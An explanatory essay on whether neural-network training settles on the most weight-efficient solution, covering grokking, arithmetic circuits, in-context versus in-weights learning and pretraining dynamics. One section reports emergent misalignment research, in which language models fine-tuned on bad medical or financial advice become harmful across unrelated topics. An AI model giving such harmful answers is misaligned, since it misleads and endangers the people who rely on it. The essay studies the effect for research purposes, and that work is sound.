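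A transformer trained only on addition can learn a complete procedure for it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a network on six-digit addition and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network used the copied circuits for both operations. The heuristics in pretrained models are therefore not due to a limit of the architecture, and may instead reflect what training on general text rewards.

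Language models are harder to analyze because there are so many methods they might use. Researchers have no explicit solution to filter for, so they have to decide what to look for in a pretrained model. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of heuristic by inspecting neurons, and they acknowledge that the categories reflect human ideas. Anthropic's features don't depend on a list of expected patterns, but people still label and group them. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

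Elimination doesn't work well either, because after a researcher removes the known heuristics from a language model, the remainder could be stored sums, unrecognized heuristics, or machinery for other tasks. These studies of pretrained models also don't compare sums that appeared in the training text with sums that did not, which is how researchers distinguish storage from computation in small networks.

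The clearest example of lookup and a multi-step procedure coexisting on one question comes from factual recall. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, as it did in the small transformers after grokking. But their map of the model's computation also contained a shortcut that skips this step, and the replacement doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes.

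## Do larger models also settle on the more efficient solution?

According to the efficiency account, if two solutions fit the training data equally well, training with weight decay should end with the one that needs the smaller weight norm. This should also hold for tasks other than arithmetic.

On modular addition, both circuits can get every training pair right, so comparing them is simple. Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and learning speed to matter in language models too, but caution that efficiency is less well defined there because no circuit predicts the training text perfectly. A language model also needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in learning speed and efficiency. The circuits may also interfere with each other or compete for room in the model's internal values, and the parameter norm doesn't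 measure either effect.

When two solutions A and B fit the data unequally well, their losses have to enter the comparison. Training with weight decay of strength α favors A if

$$L_A + \frac{\alpha}{2}P_A^2 \;<\; L_B + \frac{\alpha}{2}P_B^2,$$

where L is the training loss and P the norm. Suppose A has a loss 0.5 higher than B, but a squared norm 2,000 smaller. At α = 0.001, the smaller norm saves 1.0 and A wins. At α = 0.0002, it saves only 0.2 and B wins. The strength of weight decay cancels out when both solutions fit perfectly, but here it can decide the outcome.

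A test of efficiency has to compare both the norm and the loss of two solutions. A late rise in test scores resembles grokking, but several explanations that don't involve efficiency would also account for it.

### Harmful in one domain or in all of them

The most direct test so far uses fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a small dataset. A language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain often gives harmful answers to unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its data by giving bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming harmful in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced both solutions and compared them in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

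The comparison is between a narrow rule and a broad one, since neither solution is a lookup table. The team tested the models on medical questions that were not in the training data, and misalignment was about the same whether or not a question's topic had been left out of training entirely.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the broad solution, a model that was harmful in general. The narrow solution, a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, was difficult to obtain. Mixing in good advice from other domains still produced a generally harmful model when only a sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the general harm, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

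What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on bad medical advice} + \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original chat model. The team computed it on examples from other domains, such as finance, which GPT-4o had written to match the medical ones. With a weak penalty, a model could appear narrow, but general harm returned when the team scaled up the trained weights. The team compared only narrow solutions that passed this scaling check.

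The team trained three kinds of small addition to layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's internal values, and LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which add the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The norm in this experiment measures the size of the addition, not the size of all the model's weights.

To measure efficiency, Turner and colleagues scaled each finished addition up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. To measure stability, they replaced part of each addition x with noise y at right angles to it:

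$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y.$$

At ε = 0.6, for example, the result keeps 80% of x. The results were:

| | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Bad advice on medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Norm at which training loss is lowest | Smaller | Typically larger |
| Training loss at that norm | Lower | Higher |
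| Increase in loss from noise | Slower | Faster |

The team also removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them. The models returned to the broad solution, both with the steering vector and with the adapters. Training a broadly harmful model with the penalty eventually made it narrow, which Turner and colleagues don't find surprising because the penalty pushes strongly toward the narrow solution.

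On modular addition, the more efficient solution was also the one people wanted, but here the favored solution is broader and worse from the developers' point of view. Efficiency depends on norms and losses, so it gives no reason to expect that the more efficient of two general rules is the intended one.

### Is efficiency the reason?

The broad solution has both a smaller norm and a lower training loss, so training should favor it even without weight decay. The experiment shows that the favored solution is the more efficient one, but not that efficiency decides the outcome. To test that, researchers would need two solutions with equal losses, or a narrow solution with a slightly lower loss than the broad one, and would then check whether weight decay changes which one the model learns.

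Part of the difference in loss also comes from the experiment's design. The narrow solution had to satisfy an extra condition during training, and adding a condition cannot reduce the lowest loss a model can reach. There may also be a narrow solution with equally low loss that training with the penalty did not find.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, hoping the runs would settle on different solutions. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on general questions. The largest difference in behavior among these pairs was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more answers. This makes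 an easily reached narrow solution less likely, at least for this model and dataset. But Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same solution, so the search may have explored few alternatives. They also cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues that used measures of efficiency and stability and again found the broad solution easier to reach.

Why the broad solution should have a lower loss even on medical questions is less clear. In a discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that a narrow model needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that the loss punishes the check's mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when its check works, but only 0.001 in the 5% of cases where the check fails. Its average loss is

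$$0.95 \times 0.105 + 0.05 \times 6.91 \approx 0.45.$$

A broad model that always gives the training answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, even though its average probability is lower. A commenter objects that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model in doubt could treat a question as medical. The researcher presents the idea as a possible explanation, and the post doesn't measure how often such a check fails.

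Another result in the post is closer to what happens on modular addition. When the team trained repeatedly on very few examples, about four for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 adapter, the model stayed narrow. One would expect this if storing a handful of answers is more efficient than changing behavior in general, as in the argument for a critical dataset size. But these models also gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin, so they may just have learned less. The team did not report norms for these models.

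Other explanations of the breadth don't require comparing norms. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares two formats of training data with the same underlying meaning. Data written as requests for advice, which resemble the evaluation questions, led to significantly more misalignment than data written as functions to complete. Some of the breadth may therefore depend on how similar the new questions look to the training examples.

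Fine-tuning may also erase some of a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Learning a general rule to be harmful would not help a model fit good answers, so something else must be involved in that case. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad generalization is contested, and reports that measured misalignment can change substantially when different judges score the same answers.

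### Learning from context or recalling from weights

Weight decay has more clearly changed which strategy a model settles on when the choice is between in-context and in-weights learning. A transformer can often work out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. With in-weights learning, it relies on associations stored during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on a task that either strategy could solve.

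Each input showed eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize it instead. To find out which strategy a model used, the team gave it inputs with two classes randomly relabeled 0 and 1, which made memorized labels useless.

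Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning in a 12-layer transformer developed first and then slowly disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Most of their runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 and missed the effect. They call it the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from the more general strategy to the less general one.

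With a penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning no longer faded within the time tested, and in-weights learning faded in some runs. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context circuit has a smaller norm than the in-weights circuit. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains the result, since copying a label from the context is a general method, and weight decay should favor general methods when there is enough data.

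The pattern fits the inequality above. Without weight decay, the network settles on the circuit with the lower loss, and with enough weight decay, it can settle on the one with the smaller norm. But the team didn't measure the norm of either circuit at a given loss. Inferring the norms from the effect of weight decay assumes the theory that the result is supposed to support.

Another experiment applied weight decay to only some of the weights. In-context learning still faded when the penalty covered only the attention layers, but it faded less when the penalty covered only the neuron layers or the part that processes images. Other research suggests that transformers store much of their in-weights knowledge in the neuron layers. If so, it matters which weights the penalty covers, and a single norm for the whole network can hide this.

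### Rivals that share their parts

The strategy that replaces in-context learning uses memorized labels but still depends on the input. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with two attention layers and no neuron layers, trained on 12,800 classes. At the end of training, it chose the correct label out of two 98.7% of the time if that label appeared in the input, even next to the wrong image. If the label was missing, its accuracy over all 12,800 labels was 0.08%. The network had stored which label belongs to each class, but it had to find that label in the input before it could output it.

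This hybrid strategy and in-context learning use the same second-layer heads, which copy a label to the output, but the first layer changes during training. Its heads first attach information about each image to the label that follows it, as in-context learning requires. Later, they attend to the label itself, and the second layer uses the stored association to select it. When the team replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the checkpoints' behavior hardly changed.

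The shared part also helps in-context learning to develop. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a network starting from random weights was stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when the team gave it the second layer of a network that had settled on the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They reproduce it in a toy model with the loss

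$$(\ell_1 + \mu)\,\ell_2 + \alpha_c\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ measure how far each strategy is from being fully learned. Both strategies need two shared parts, while $a$ belongs only to in-context learning and $d$ only to the hybrid. The last term, with strength $\alpha_c$, penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$. If $\mu$ is positive, in-context learning alone cannot bring the loss to zero, so it appears first and the hybrid later replaces it. If $\mu$ is zero, the model keeps whichever strategy it learns faster.

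In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, and imperfect matches increase its loss. Based on the toy model, the team made the matching image in the context identical to the one to be labeled. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. Changing the data to remove one strategy's disadvantage in loss can therefore also change which strategy wins, with no change in weight decay.

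These results make it harder to assign each strategy a separate norm. The strategies share weights in the second layer, and how much adding one strategy increases the norm depends on how much of the other the network has already learned. Varma raised the same problem about his two-table model.

### When does the general strategy give way?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predict which strategy a model will use from each strategy's loss and complexity, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In one of their tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next one. The training data come from D urns, each with its own mix of ball types. A memorizing predictor works out which of the D urns the balls probably came from. A generalizing predictor estimates the mix from the balls it has seen, so it also works on new urns.

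Unlike in modular addition, the memorizing predictor fits the training data better than the generalizing one, because it can use information about the training urns. With an intermediate number of urns, the transformers first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. With more urns, they behaved like the generalizing predictor for longer.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance after N training steps by the logarithm of the odds of memorizing over generalizing:

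$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta C(D).$$

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is its disadvantage in complexity. The constants γ and a describe how quickly evidence from training accumulates. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favors the general strategy. The first term grows with N, and the two strategies are evenly matched at

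$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

If a = 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio inside the brackets quadruples the time. More urns make memorization more complex and reduce its loss advantage over the general strategy, so the general strategy lasts disproportionately longer. If the two strategies make nearly identical predictions on the training data, memorization may never replace the general strategy in practice.

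After the researchers fitted three constants for each task, the formula's estimate of the balance between strategies correlated with the transformers' behavior at 0.98 or 0.99 on all three tasks. This is strong evidence for a tradeoff between loss and some form of complexity. It doesn't test circuit efficiency, because the researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data and never measured the weight norm the predictor needs. They acknowledge that they use a simple assumption to link this estimate to how hard it is to build a predictor in a transformer. They also discuss work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on the linear regression version of the task, which reaches a similar tradeoff using a complexity measure that depends on the architecture, but tests it only qualitatively.

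The formula also differs from weight decay in the long run. Its complexity term stays fixed while the evidence for the solution with lower loss keeps growing, so it eventually favors memorization whenever memorization fits the data better. Weight decay acts at every step, so by the inequality above, it can permanently favor a general solution with slightly higher loss. The regularized runs in the 2023 study by Singh and colleagues look more like what weight decay would produce, although longer training could still change the result.

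Larger models don't consistently favor the general strategy in these experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider neuron layers led to more memorization, and the complexity penalty they fitted fell as the layers widened. In the 2023 experiments on handwritten characters, adding layers had no consistent effect. A longer list of internal values for each symbol made in-context learning fade more slowly, probably because the two strategies competed less for space. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because extra neurons give a network more places to store answers, while longer lists give both strategies more space to pass on their results. But knowing only that a model is larger isn't enough to predict which strategy it will use.

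### Does grokking happen during language-model pretraining?

Evidence from full-scale pretraining shows a pattern like grokking, but does little to test whether models settle on the more efficient solution. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that passes each piece of text through a selection of its many subnetworks, called experts. Scores on mathematics, code and knowledge benchmarks kept improving after the loss on the corresponding training examples had leveled off, and the timing differed between kinds of data. Over the same period, the sequences of experts that examples passed through became simpler and more alike. Li and colleagues interpret this as a move from memorization to generalization.

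One objection is that OLMoE made essentially a single pass through its training data. In the arithmetic experiments, the training set stays the same while test accuracy rises, so the improvement can't come from new examples. A model in pretraining keeps training on new text, which could improve its benchmark scores without changing how it processes earlier text. Its training loss also levels off well above zero, so it never reaches a stage where it has fitted all the data and further training only affects whether it uses the memorizing or the generalizing solution.

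The routing results are more specific than the scores but also ambiguous. Examples could share more experts because the model now applies a general rule to them, or because the part that selects experts has become better at sorting text by subject. Li and colleagues did not isolate memorizing and generalizing circuits or compare their norms, so their findings neither support nor contradict the efficiency account. Nikankin and colleagues did examine how Pythia does arithmetic internally, and found that this ability developed gradually, with no switch from one mechanism to another.

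When Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023, no one had documented the reverse change, from in-context learning to recall, in large language models. They suggest that ordinary language delays this change because it contains many different words, most of them rare. In their small models, more classes slowed the loss of in-context learning, as did a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes. When the mix was extremely uneven, in-context learning never developed, because storing the few common classes was enough for most of the training data.
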